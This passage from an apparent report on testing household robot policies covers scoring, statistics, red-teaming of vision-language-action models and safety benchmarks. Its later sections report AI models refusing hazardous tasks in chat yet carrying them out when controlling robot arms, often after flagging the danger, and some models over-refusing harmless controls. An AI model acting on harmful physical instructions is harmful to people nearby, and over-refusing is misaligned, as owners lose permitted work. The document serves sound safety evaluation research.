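The extra training raised the LIBERO-Plus score by almost 12 points but did not improve the LIBERO-Pro2.0 scores, even though both benchmarks change things like the camera and the robot's starting position. LIBERO-Pro2.0 has only eight tasks, so a small improvement might not have shown up.

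Training on perturbations can make a policy worse at handling some kinds of change. Libra-VLA's overall LIBERO-Plus score rose from 79.5% to 82.3% after such training. Its score rose from 68.9% to 94.5% with new camera viewpoints, but fell from 92.7% to 83.2% with changed instructions and from 48.8% to 41.8% with new robot starting positions.

RageVLA is harder to judge. Singh and Kanjilal generated about 133,000 training demonstrations by placing objects at random, moving tasks to other rooms and tables, and paraphrasing instructions. They did not copy any layouts from LIBERO-PRO, but random placement can produce its swapped layouts, so the position test is not very new to RageVLA. This is a reasonable way to train a household robot, since objects in a home can be almost anywhere, and the position score is good evidence that the method handles changes in position, but not that it handles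 other kinds of change. Singh and Kanjilal did not vary the objects' colours or textures in training, and RageVLA scored well below π0.5 when LIBERO-PRO changed the objects' appearance.

Testers can meet this objection by using new perturbations. Someone other than the developer should create them after the policy is final, and at least some should change something that the training data did not vary. For RageVLA, that could mean new textures or a different camera position. Changing the random seed in the developer's generator is not enough, because it only produces more examples from the same range. Testers can also make larger changes than those in training, combine changes, or use a program to search for changes that cause failures.

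Once a perturbation set is published, later policies may train on it, so it may no longer test them on unseen changes. To check that a new set is no harder than the old one, a tester can run an old, unchanged policy on both, much as they can check new ALFWorld games by running its hand-written solver.

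## Scoring trials and deciding how many to run

Figure's 56% and the 99.1% in Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) differ partly because of how trials were scored. One success on Figure's towel chore required four towels, while Sunday counted each garment separately. Testers have to set rules like these before the first trial, then run enough trials in enough homes for the percentage to be informative.

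### Full-task success and task progress

Full-task success gives credit only when the robot finishes every part of a chore. Task progress gives partial credit for the steps it completes. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, show how far apart the two can be. They tested three policies on a pair of robot arms that had to pick up two spatulas, flip a pancake, lift it and put it on a plate. The last column below treats these as five equal steps, with one for each spatula:

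| Policy | Both spatulas | Flip | Lift | Full task | Task progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 | 15 of 18 (83%) | 93% |
| B | 17 of 17 | 16 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 11 of 17 (65%) | 86% |
| C | 23 of 23 | 23 of 23 | 5 of 23 | 4 of 23 (17%) | 68% |

Policy C has a very low full-task success rate, but it never failed before the lift, so a developer knows to work on the lift. Its 68% progress score would mislead a user, who would get a pancake only about one time in six. The score also depends on how the tester divides the chore into steps. If the two spatulas counted as one step, policy C's score would fall to 60%.

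Partial credit makes it easier to tell two policies apart, because each trial provides more information. Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) compared large behaviour models, which are policies trained on many tasks, with policies trained on a single task. On five complex real-world tasks, such as setting a breakfast table, the pretrained model was significantly better on two when scored by success rate and on four when scored by task progress.

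For a claim about usefulness in the home, the main figure should be full-task success, with the counts for each step beside it.

### Rules to settle before the first trial

Even a simple chore needs a written definition of success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recall watching a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate, then put the cup on the table and tip it over. Two of the three researchers watching thought the robot had failed, and the third thought it had succeeded. They recommend that the person who designed the behaviour write the definition and someone else judge the trials, which makes gaps in the wording easier to spot.

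**Time limits.** In the Toyota study, policies for turning a mug the right way up succeeded more often on the real robot than in simulation. The simulator stopped each trial after a fixed time, while the real robot's operators decided when to stop. When the researchers applied the simulator's limit to the real trials, the real robot's success rate was similarly low.

A time limit would also lower Sunday's success rate. Its robot took a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds per successful fold, but a tenth of the successful folds took more than about 3 minutes 14 seconds. Under Figure's limit of three minutes per towel, those folds would have been failures, and the rate would have been at most about 89%. The comparison is rough because some clothes take longer to fold than towels and Sunday's robot was not working to that limit.

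**Human interventions.** Figure counted any safety intervention as a failure, which is a sensible rule for a robot that will work unsupervised. Testers who allow some help should report how often the robot needed it. They should also list in advance the faults that cancel a trial, such as a broken motor, and report how many trials they cancelled.

A trial can reasonably allow retries, as Sunday did, because a robot that drops a shirt and picks it up again has done what its owner wants. But restarting the trial after a failure inflates the success rate. A robot that succeeds 60% of the time would appear to succeed 84% of the time if each failed trial could be restarted once.

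The Toyota researchers had a second group of people recheck about 27% of nearly 2,700 real trials. The two groups disagreed about overall success in 2.3% of the rechecked trials. Errors at that rate hardly matter for a robot that succeeds half the time, but Sunday's robot failed in only 0.9% of its attempts, so they could more than double the number of failures or hide them all. Sunday reasonably guarded against this by fixing the scoring rules beforehand, having a second person independently review every grade, and publishing the videos.

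The judge also should not know which policy is running, as in the blind tests described earlier. Kress-Gazit and colleagues add that the people who recorded the demonstrations should not run the trials, because they know how to arrange a scene so that the robot succeeds.

### Converting between items and whole chores

If a robot succeeds with each item with probability q, and the items are independent, its chance of succeeding with all k items is

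full-task success = q^k

This makes it possible to convert the published figures:

| Test | Published result | Equivalent if items are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Figure, towels | 62% for all four towels | 89% per towel |
| Figure, toys | 40% for all 13 to 15 toys | About 94% per toy |
| Sunday, clothes | 99.1% per garment (778 of 785) | 96% for four garments in a row |

The toy chore had Figure's lowest success rate, but by this calculation the robot handled a single toy slightly more reliably than a single towel. The chore was harder mainly because the robot had about 14 chances to fail.

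Independence is a strong assumption. The four towels in a trial share a table, a room and a camera view, so a robot that fails on one may well fail on the others. The rate per towel could be anywhere from 62%, if no towels were folded properly in the failed trials, to about 91%, if each failed trial went wrong on just one towel. The 89% estimate is close to the top of that range. Figure could settle the question by publishing the number of towels folded properly in each trial.

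The conversion of Sunday's result depends less on how failures cluster. If every garment has the same 99.1% chance of success, the chance of four successes in a row is between about 96% and 99% for any pattern of clustering.

Even in the same units, the two tests are not equivalent. Towels are simpler shapes than shirts, but Figure's robot also had to put each towel in a basket. Sunday left out socks, bras, underwear and accessories because people normally pair, sort or hang them.

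Success rates also depend on the quality required. Sunday counted an attempt as successful if the robot folded and stacked the garment without help, and graded neatness separately, from one to five stars. Requiring at least four stars would lower its success rate only to 97%, while requiring five, which means no sleeve sticking out and no edges more than two inches out of line, would lower it to 73%. An owner might well accept four stars, but readers need to know which standard a reported success rate uses.

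### The uncertainty in a success rate

A robot that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials could have a true success rate well above or below 80%. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Over many repeated tests, about 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate.

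| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 25 of 50 | 50% | 37% to 63% |
| 237 of 420 (Figure) | 56% | 52% to 61% |
| 778 of 785 (Sunday) | 99.1% | 98.2% to 99.6% |

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, note that robotics studies usually run only 10 to 60 trials in each setting, because people have to reset the scene after each trial. Ten trials can distinguish a robot that usually works from one that almost never does, but they reveal little about smaller differences.

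To choose the number of trials in advance, a tester can pick an acceptable margin of error, w, and run about

n = p(1 − p) × (1.96 / w)²

When the success rate is near 50%, a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires about 96 trials, and a margin of 5 points requires about 384. A report should always give the number of successes and trials, because "80%" could mean 8 of 10 or 800 of 1,000.

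### Why trials in one home are worth less

The Wilson interval assumes that trials are independent, but trials in the same home are not. If a bed is too low for the robot on the first attempt, it will probably be too low on the next six, and those attempts will add little information about other homes. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of trials per home and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the results of two trials in the same home. If ρ is 0, it makes no difference which home a trial takes place in. If ρ is 1, every trial in a home has the same result. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials they are worth.

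Figure ran 420 trials in 30 homes, an average of 14 per home. The correlation between trials in the same home, ρ, can't be calculated from the published totals, so it has to be assumed. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 13 × 0.2 = 3.6, so the 420 trials give about as much information as 117 independent ones, and the confidence interval widens from 52–61% to 47–65%.

A ρ of 0.2 would mean that the true success rate varies between homes with a standard deviation of about 22 points, which seems plausible because beds, floors and furniture differ so much. But ρ could also be lower, partly because each home's trials covered three chores, and a robot that has trouble with the bed may still handle the towels well. With a ρ of 0.05, the trials would be worth about 255 independent trials, and the interval would be 50% to 62%.

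Correlation between trials in the same home reduces the effective sample size much more when there are only a few homes. Physical Intelligence ran about 90 trials of π0.5 in three real homes. If that correlation (ρ) were 0.2, those trials would be equivalent to about 13 independent trials.

Adding homes therefore helps more than adding trials in the same homes, as this table shows for a ρ of 0.2 and a success rate of 56%:

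| Homes | Trials per home | Total trials | Worth | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14 | 420 | 117 | 9 points |
| 30 | 28 | 840 | 131 | 8 points |
| 60 | 7 | 420 | 191 | 7 points |
| 60 | 14 | 840 | 233 | 6 points |
| 420 | 1 | 420 | 420 | 5 points |

Spreading Figure's 420 trials over 60 homes instead of 30 would improve the estimate more than doubling the trials in the original 30, which would hardly help. If the correlation between results in the same home is 0.2, any number of trials in 30 homes is worth at most 30/0.2 = 150 independent trials.

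One trial per home is rarely practical, because someone has to find each home, get permission and transport the robot. If setting up in a new home costs as much as C trials, the most efficient number of trials per home is about

√(C × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

If C is 20 and ρ is 0.2, this gives about nine trials per home. A tester who wants to see how success varies between homes also needs several trials in each home.

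Sunday does not say how many homes its 785 attempts took place in, so readers cannot make this adjustment. If there were only a few, the interval of 98.2% to 99.6% is probably too narrow for homes in general.

### Comparing two policies

Different starting states can make equally good policies look very different. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies five times from each of the same five starting states. One succeeded in 18 of 25 trials and the other in 20. Both always succeeded from three of the states, but from the other two, the first succeeded in 3 of 10 trials and the second in 5 of 10. If one policy had started mostly from the easy states and the other mostly from the hard ones, their scores would have differed greatly because of the starting states.

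Conditions can also change without anyone noticing. After a laboratory reorganisation, the researchers reran the first policy from four of the same starting states. It failed all eight trials, though it had earlier succeeded in 13 of 20 from those states. If they had tested one policy before the reorganisation and the other after it, they could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

The Toyota researchers dealt with both problems by running trials in groups. They set up one starting state, ran every policy from it in random order, then moved on to the next. To put everything back in place, the operator used an image of the intended scene laid over the live camera picture. The operator did not know which policy was running.

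Figure matched starting conditions less strictly. According to Tencent Tech, Figure reset the scene by the same rules for both policies, but each trial had its own starting arrangement. That is good enough when one policy succeeds 8% of the time and the other 56%, but a smaller difference would need closer matching.

Matching also allows a more sensitive test. Suppose two policies each attempt a chore from the same 50 starting states:

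| | Old policy succeeds | Old policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| **New policy succeeds** | 25 | 12 |
| **New policy fails** | 3 | 10 |

The new policy succeeds 37 times and the old one 28 times. If the tester ignores the pairing, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time between equally good policies, just above the usual 5% threshold. A paired test uses only the 15 states where the results differed. The new policy succeeded in 12 of those, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance 3.5% of the time. Running both policies in every home has a similar benefit, because a difficult home lowers both scores.

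The Toyota researchers point out that policies shouldn't be compared by checking whether their separate intervals overlap. If two policies succeed in 62 and 47 of 100 unpaired trials each, their intervals of 52–71% and 38–57% overlap, but the difference is statistically significant. A report should give an interval for the difference itself, which here is about 1 to 28 percentage points.

Small differences take a surprising number of trials to detect. For an unpaired comparison with a policy that succeeds 50% of the time, these are the approximate numbers needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement:

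| Success rate of the better policy | Trials per policy |
|---|---|
| 80% | 36 |
| 70% | 90 |
| 60% | 385 |

The Toyota researchers ran 50 real trials per task for each policy and condition, so they would probably have missed an improvement in success rate from 50% to 60% on any one task. They made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates of around 50%, because two policies that both succeed nearly every time are difficult to tell apart.

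### Stopping early without cheating

If a tester runs 30 trials, finds no clear winner, then runs ten more and checks again with an ordinary statistical test, the risk of declaring a winner by luck goes up. Checking at five evenly spaced points, each time with a 5% threshold, gives about a 14% chance of finding a difference that isn't there. Sequential tests avoid this problem by requiring stronger evidence to stop early.

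Snyder and colleagues developed STEP, a sequential test for comparing two policies on success-or-failure results. The tester chooses the acceptable risk of error and the maximum number of trials in advance. After each pair of trials, the test either identifies the better policy or continues. If the policies are still too close at the maximum, the test ends without a decision. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best existing sequential methods.

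*Beyond Binary Success* extends the idea to task progress with a method called N-SCORE. The tester starts with an evidence score of 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiplies it by

1 + ξ × (new policy's progress − old policy's progress)

Progress and ξ (xi) both range from 0 to 1, and the method sets ξ using only the earlier trials. To limit the risk of error to 5%, the tester declares the new policy better only once the score reaches 20. If the new policy is no better, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check the score after every pair without raising the risk above 5%.

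For example, suppose the new policy always completes 40 percentage points more of the chore and ξ stays at 0.5. Each pair multiplies the score by 1.2, so the score passes 20 after 17 pairs. If both policies always failed to finish the chore, a test based on full-task success would never find a difference. In the paper's experiments, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than a test with a fixed number of trials, and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that used only success or failure. However, a policy can earn more partial credit without finishing the chore more often.

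Comparing several policies increases the chance of a false result. Five policies make ten pairs, so the Toyota researchers would divide the 5% risk of a false result among them, allowing 0.5% per pair. They also note that their results apply only to the particular models tested and don't account for randomness in training. To claim that one training method is better than another, a developer should train several models with each.

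### Reporting the gap, the spread and the worst home

Suppose a tester runs 12 trials in each of ten held-out homes and gets 11, 10, 10, 9, 9, 9, 8, 8, 7 and 1 successes. The total is 82 of 120, or 68%. A report should list all ten counts beside the average, because the average alone doesn't show that only one trial succeeded in the last home.

The tester can also estimate the design effect from these counts. If the homes differed only by luck, the variance of the counts would be about 12 × 0.68 × 0.32 = 2.6. The actual variance is 7.7, so the design effect is about 3, and the 120 trials give about as much information as 40 independent ones. The interval for the average is therefore about 53% to 81%, compared with 60% to 76% if the tester treats the trials as independent. With only ten homes this estimate is rough, but it is better than assuming a value for ρ.

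The generalisation gap needs an interval too. If the same robot succeeded in 90% of trials in ten of its training homes, with a standard deviation of 9 points across homes, the gap is 22 points. Treating each home's success rate as a single observation gives an interval of about 4 to 39 points, so the robot probably does worse in new homes, but the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Sunday's results show why this matters. It tested how the gap changed as it increased the amount of pretraining data:

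| Share of pretraining data | Familiar conditions | Held-out conditions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 14% | 82 points |
| 12% | 100% | 90% | 10 points |
| 25% | 100% | 92% | 8 points |
| 50% | 100% | 96% | 4 points |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

Each success rate comes from 50 trials. The fall from 82 points to 10 is far too large to be luck, but the later steps are less certain. Held-out success rose from 90% to 100%, a difference of five trials, and two equally good models would differ by that much by chance about 6% of the time. The steady trend makes a real improvement more likely. However, a gap of 0 does not rule out a difference, since 50 successes in 50 trials are compatible with a true rate as low as about 93%.

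With enough homes, one will look bad by luck, so the worst home's result needs careful interpretation. If Figure's robot had the same 56% chance of success in all 30 homes, with 14 trials in each, the worst home would typically show only about 4 successes. In the ten-home example, luck alone would produce a home with 1 success in 12 trials less than once in a thousand such tests.

A tester can check a suspiciously low score in one home by running new trials there and reporting them separately. If the low score was luck, the new score will usually be closer to the average. If the robot fails again, the report should describe what went wrong. Kress-Gazit and colleagues described the failures of two policies that put an energy bar on a tray. The policies succeeded 13 and 14 times in 20. When the first failed, it mostly missed the grasp or dropped the bar, while the second picked up the bar every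 time but sometimes put it in the wrong place.

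## What a claim of robustness needs beyond zero-shot success

A success rate in new homes, even one with a careful margin of error, doesn't tell a household whether it can leave the robot running while everyone is out. Developers make several different claims about new homes, and the stronger ones need more evidence than an average can provide. From weakest to strongest, they are:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
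|---|---|
| It can happen | One complete success in a new home, with no human help and a stated rule for success |
| It happens at this average rate | Every trial counted, in homes sampled from a stated population |
| It is no worse than in familiar homes | A test-home control, and an interval for the difference that rules out any drop large enough to matter |
| It is reliable enough to leave alone | Long runs without failure in many homes, with harmful failures counted separately |
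| It holds across a stated range, bad cases included | The range in writing, results for each difficult part of it, and a determined search for failures inside it |

Much of the dispute over Helix 2.5 arose because Figure published an average rate and its critics judged it as a claim of reliability.

The order is only rough, since a robot can be no worse in new homes and still be unreliable everywhere.

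A small test will often find no significant difference even if one exists, so a claim of "no worse" is easy to get wrong. The tester should decide beforehand how large a drop would matter, then run enough trials to rule it out. If the robot's true success rate is 80% in both settings, the test needs about 250 independent trials in each to have a good chance of ruling out a drop of 10 percentage points, and about 1,000 to rule out a drop of 5.

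### Matching the test to the use

An average success rate is useful to buyers only if the test homes and chores resemble theirs. Testers therefore need to sample homes from the intended population and the chores people in them would ask for, then weight each result by how often that situation occurs.

Felix and Yanase (2026), in *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume*, propose a test along these lines for a low-cost robot that they are developing. It is a plan, with no results yet. They would test four held-out conditions and weight the success rate in each by its share of a sample of real requests. The shares and success rates below are invented to show the effect:

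| Held-out condition | Household example | Share of requests | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen object, seen environment | A new kettle in a training kitchen | 5% | 85% |
| Unseen environment, seen task | Making a bed in a buyer's home | 65% | 50% |
| Unseen task, seen environment | Polishing shoes in a training home | 5% | 60% |
| Unseen combination of task and environment | Polishing shoes in a buyer's home | 25% | 10% |

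The unweighted average is 51%, but the weighted average is 42%, because the robot does best in training homes, where few buyers will use it.

The proposal does not specify whether an "unseen combination" means that both the task and the home are new, as in the table, or that a familiar task and a familiar home have not occurred together before, which would probably be much easier. The requests would come from developers building applications on the robot, whose needs may differ from those of a family with small children. Felix and Yanase acknowledge that their contributors may cluster in certain regions and settings.

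A log of requests to robots already in use can also be misleading. Owners soon stop asking for chores that the robot gets wrong, so the log will contain too few difficult ones. It would be better to ask people what they want done before they know what the robot can do.

Real use also lasts longer than a single trial. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) recommends reporting how many clarifying questions the robot asks, how it handles corrections and interruptions, and how often a person has to step in. The paper found no benchmark that measures whether real robots do what real users want over repeated sessions.

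### What a run of successes can rule out

Suppose a robot completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a run is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a robot succeeds in all n independent trials, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would give a 5% chance of seeing no failures. This rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

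| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A claim that a robot fails less than 1% of the time needs about 300 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the same claim needs about 470 trials in total. Even a 1% failure rate might be too high for some owners, since a robot that does three chores a day would fail about 11 times a year.

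The same formula applies to homes. If a tester visits 30 randomly chosen homes and the robot works well in all of them, it could still work badly in nearly 10% of homes in the population. Running 300 trials in those 30 homes doesn't change this. To show that the robot works badly in fewer than 1% of homes, the tester would need about 300 homes, with enough trials in each to recognise a bad one.

Felix and Yanase apply the same calculation to training data to find the chance that independent contributors all miss a given situation. If each contributor has a 1% chance of covering the situation, there is still a 5% chance that 300 contributors all miss it.

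Trials alone can't establish that serious injuries are rare enough. If a million robots each did 1,000 chores a year, one injury per million chores would mean 1,000 injuries a year. Ruling out that rate would take about three million trials without an injury. Developers therefore need other evidence, such as evidence that limits on force and speed work whatever the policy does. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) points to engineering standards that classify how reliable a safety function, such as an emergency stop, has to be.

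### Searching for failures

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare failures. A tester can instead look for them deliberately, a practice known as red teaming.

One approach varies the instruction. In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024) gave a vision-language model a picture of the scene and a short task description, and had it write instructions meant to challenge the robot. They could then show it the instructions that had caused failures and ask for more like them. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark, the policy 3D-Diffuser succeeded 90% of the time with the original instructions and 53% with the generated ones. On RLBench, another simulated benchmark, its success rate fell from 79% to 3%, even without the feedback step. Karnik and colleagues suspect that RLBench's original instructions were too formulaic to prepare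 the policy for ordinary speech. Many of the CALVIN instructions also caused failures in a second policy that was not used in the search, so the failures were not just due to a quirk of the first.

Another approach is to alter the scene but not the instruction. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added one risky object to LIBERO scenes. They recorded the gripper's path in normal runs and placed the object near it, checking that the task was still possible. They then alternated between running the policy and moving the object closer to the path, stopping when the robot did something unsafe, such as hitting the object, or after ten rounds. Across six VLAs, the final scenes produced the intended unsafe behaviour in 64.9% to 95.5% of episodes.

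OpenVLA had the lowest rate of hazards and π0.5 the highest, but that doesn't show OpenVLA is safer. Some hazards arise only after the robot completes an earlier step, and OpenVLA probably reached them less often because it was worse at the tasks.

Other searches for failures change the objects or the camera images. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) looks for small changes in an object's shape that cause grasping, insertion or drawer opening to fail catastrophically. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) edits camera images to show different surroundings and predicts which changes will cause failures, without running the robot.

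The 95.5% is not an estimate of how often π0.5 would do something unsafe in a home. In the notation used earlier, where p(c) is the probability of a condition and s(c) the chance of success in it, the failure rate in use is

the sum over all c of p(c) × (1 − s(c))

A search looks for conditions where the success rate s(c) is low and ignores p(c), how often those conditions occur. Suppose a glass is equally likely to stand in any of 1,000 places on a counter, and the robot would knock it over in ten of them. The robot would knock over the glass in 1% of trials, but a good search would find one of the ten places almost every time. To estimate the failure rate in deployment, the tester would have to find out how often glasses stand in those places in real kitchens.

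Searching for failures is most useful for testing the strongest claim in the table, that the robot works throughout a stated range, because one genuine failure inside that range disproves it. A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence, because it may have missed the conditions that cause them. A report should state what the search could change and how many attempts were made. If the developer retrains the robot on the failures, someone should run a new search.

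### Why the kind of failure matters

A success rate counts every failure equally, whether the robot drops a towel, breaks a glass or injures a child. The owner can pick up a towel in a few seconds, but broken glass has to be swept up and may cut someone, and no number of successful tasks can make up for an injured child. A report should therefore count each kind of failure separately and set a limit for each in advance. A test of 300 trials without a failure might be enough to support a claim about dropped towels, but it would be far too small to support one about injuries.

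Testers who record only whether the robot finished the chore will count some harmful trials as successes, because the robot can do the chore but break something on the way. Zhang and colleagues found that most unsafe episodes occurred while the robot was completing or attempting the task, and few involved a complete breakdown.

A robot can also fail a chore safely. The robot tests in *LEASH* (2026) label some outcomes "harm" and others "safe incomplete", such as when the robot sees a hazard and doesn't attempt the grasp. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue that safety protections should hold in unfamiliar situations even when the robot can't do what it was asked. Stopping is not always enough, because a robot that gives up while carrying a hot drink still has to put it down somewhere safe.

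They suggest testing this with pairs of nearly identical scenes. In their example, a robot has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. Moving the lamp could pull the pitcher off the table, even though the arm never touches it. The tester runs the same request with the lamp and pitcher in the same positions, once with the cord caught and once with it free. A robot that behaves identically in both has probably missed the danger. This design is good because a robot can't pass by always refusing to move the lamp.

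### Household safety tests

Most safety tests for household agents run in simulation and measure decisions more than movements. SafeAgentBench, from 2024, has 750 tasks, 450 of them hazardous. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), the most cautious of nine agents using GPT-4 refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks that had detailed instructions. Another agent, ProgPrompt, refused 7% and caused the hazardous result in 51%. In the remaining 42% it apparently neither refused nor succeeded, so a tester who counted only completed harm would mistake many of these failures for caution.

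IS-Bench tests agents in household scenes that contain hazards. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes its 161 scenarios, which contain 388 risks, and reports that prompting agents to think about safety made them safer but worse at completing the tasks. *EMBGuard* (2026) explains that some safety conditions have to hold just before a particular action and others only at the end. Checking only the final state would miss a robot that did something dangerous and then tidied up.

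ASIMOV-2.0, a 2025 set of tests from Google DeepMind, checks whether models recognize injury risks, obey the limits of a particular robot, and detect danger in video. *ARC* (2026) reports that every major model, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, violated the robot's limits at least 30% of the time. Newer models have since replaced these.

Results from late 2026 show that current models' behaviour can depend heavily on whether they are chatting or controlling a robot. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six of them on eleven tasks, five in a family kitchen and six in a laboratory. Each instruction sounds harmless, but carrying it out would be dangerous. In one task, the robot has to clear a knife off a chopping board, and the only free surface is a child's toy box. If the model declined, a scripted user pressed it up to three times to continue.

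Asked in chat what a robot should do, the models chose the dangerous action 14% of the time. When they controlled a simulated arm, they carried it out 47% of the time. On the household tasks alone, the rate rose from 14% to 52%. Three models with openly available weights accounted for the increase:

| Model | Chat | Controlling a simulated arm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
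| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |

Neither GPT model exceeded 10% in any of the six set-ups that Alt compared, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranged from 11% to 31% with no clear trend. The overall 47% therefore describes none of the models well.

Failure to notice the danger explains only some of the unsafe episodes. The model had flagged the hazard before acting in 73% of all unsafe episodes, and in 55% of those where it acted step by step and saw the results.

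Alt also ran each task without the hazard, for example with a wooden spoon in place of the knife, and found signs that the safest models were too cautious. These controls are essential because a robot that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score. The experiment has 11,480 episodes but only eleven tasks, and the objects are always in the same positions. It is therefore much better evidence of a difference between chat and control than of how often these models would be dangerous in homes.

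Experiments with openly harmful instructions found a similar gap. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that seven leading models, tested in simulation, refused a combined 73% of harmful robot instructions given as text requests, 25% when they wrote programs for the robot, and 18–19% when they directly commanded the gripper's position or the joints. These results apparently come from RoboHarm, a set of five unsafe tasks that *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) also ran on a real two-armed robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* also reports a separate experiment with a real arm, in which GPT-6 Astra had one attempt at each of five harmful tasks and carried out all five.

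In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), a model controlling a cheap arm attempted the hazardous action in all 15 trials but completed it in only four, because the arm kept failing. A better arm would probably have done more damage, so a robot's safety results can get worse as its skill improves.

### Stopping or asking when unsure

*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* also tested asking the model whether it would do each task before it moved the arm. Given the opening camera images from each trial, the model refused every hazardous request and none of the 15 harmless ones. During the trials, it mentioned the harm in only 3 of 464 calls to the robot, while most calls were about movement or grasping. Asking first therefore seems to be an effective safeguard that takes little extra computation, although with no errors in 15 harmless trials, the rate of unnecessary refusals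 could still be as high as 20%. A check at the start also can't catch a hazard that appears midway through, and the LIBERO-Pro2.0 results showed that the timing of a change can matter a lot.

ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google introduced in July 2026, tests this kind of judgement more broadly. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities:

- refusing tasks that break the robot's operating limits
- stopping when hardware fails or a person comes too close
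- keeping impossible or unfamiliar tasks from the VLA when confidence is low
- asking for human help when the instruction or scene is unclear

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's new model stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and let it resume work only once the area was clear. Google developed both the model and the test, so outside testing would make the result more convincing.

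Many motor policies can't ask questions at all. The gripper that closed on empty air after testers removed the salad dressing is one example, and *CATWAY* (2026) notes that VLAs tend to act on impossible requests in general. It chooses between acting, asking and refusing by comparing their expected costs. A simplified version of the rule is to ask when

chance of a mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of asking

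Suppose putting a towel in the wrong cupboard is five times as bad as bothering the owner with a question. The robot should then ask if it is more than 20% likely to be wrong. If it is about to pour a cleaning fluid into a bucket, and pouring the wrong fluid would be 10,000 times as bad as asking, it should ask if it is more than 0.01% likely to be wrong.

This works only if the robot's confidence is well calibrated, so that it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. The wording of a request can interfere with calibration. *CATWAY* cites a finding that rewording a request without changing its meaning changed how often an agent acted by tens of percentage points. It also cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tried something to one that refused. Developers may therefore be tempted to make robots too willing to act, which is another reason to measure harm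 separately from user satisfaction.

A fair test includes both clear and unclear requests and reports how often the robot asks in each case. A robot that asks about everything would score perfectly on the unclear requests, but most owners would soon stop using it. The test should also distinguish asking from refusing. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) has six possible responses, including asking a clarifying question, carrying on under added constraints and handing over to a person.

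### The right skill with the wrong goal

When a robot fails in a new home, it may have been unable to do the task, or it may have worked skilfully towards the wrong result. Researchers call the second case goal misgeneralisation, because the skill carries over to the new setting but the intended goal does not.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first explicit examples of goal misgeneralization in agents that learn by trial and reward. One agent learned to play CoinRun, a game in which it had to reach a coin. During training, the coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the end, often ignoring the coin. Getting the coin and running to the end had earned the same reward in training, so the agent had no way to learn which one the designers wanted. Another agent,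 trained to find cheese that was always in the same corner of a maze, still went to that corner after the researchers moved the cheese.

These were simple games, but agents that follow instructions make similar mistakes. *STEVE-1* (2023) describes a Minecraft agent that, when shown a video of someone punching a cow, sometimes ran to the nearest animal and punched that instead.

The best household evidence comes from policies trained on LIBERO. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave three VLAs new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes. π0.5 followed the new instruction in 13.2% of trials and completed the task it had been trained on in that scene in 60.9%. Most of its failures were therefore competent performances of a different task, which the 13.2% success rate alone would not show. With no instruction, π0.5 still completed 51.7% of the standard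 LIBERO tasks.

After correcting the LIBERO-PRO fault that delivered old instructions, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, labelled what π0.5 did in 381 trials with altered scenes or instructions. It followed a familiar behaviour, usually the original task, in 69% of trials and the new requirement, at least approximately, in 27%. In the other 4% it collapsed, with no coherent movement. When the researchers both swapped and shifted the objects, the arm adjusted to reach the wrong object, displaced but standing in the target's usual place, so it could not have been replaying a recording of fixed movements.

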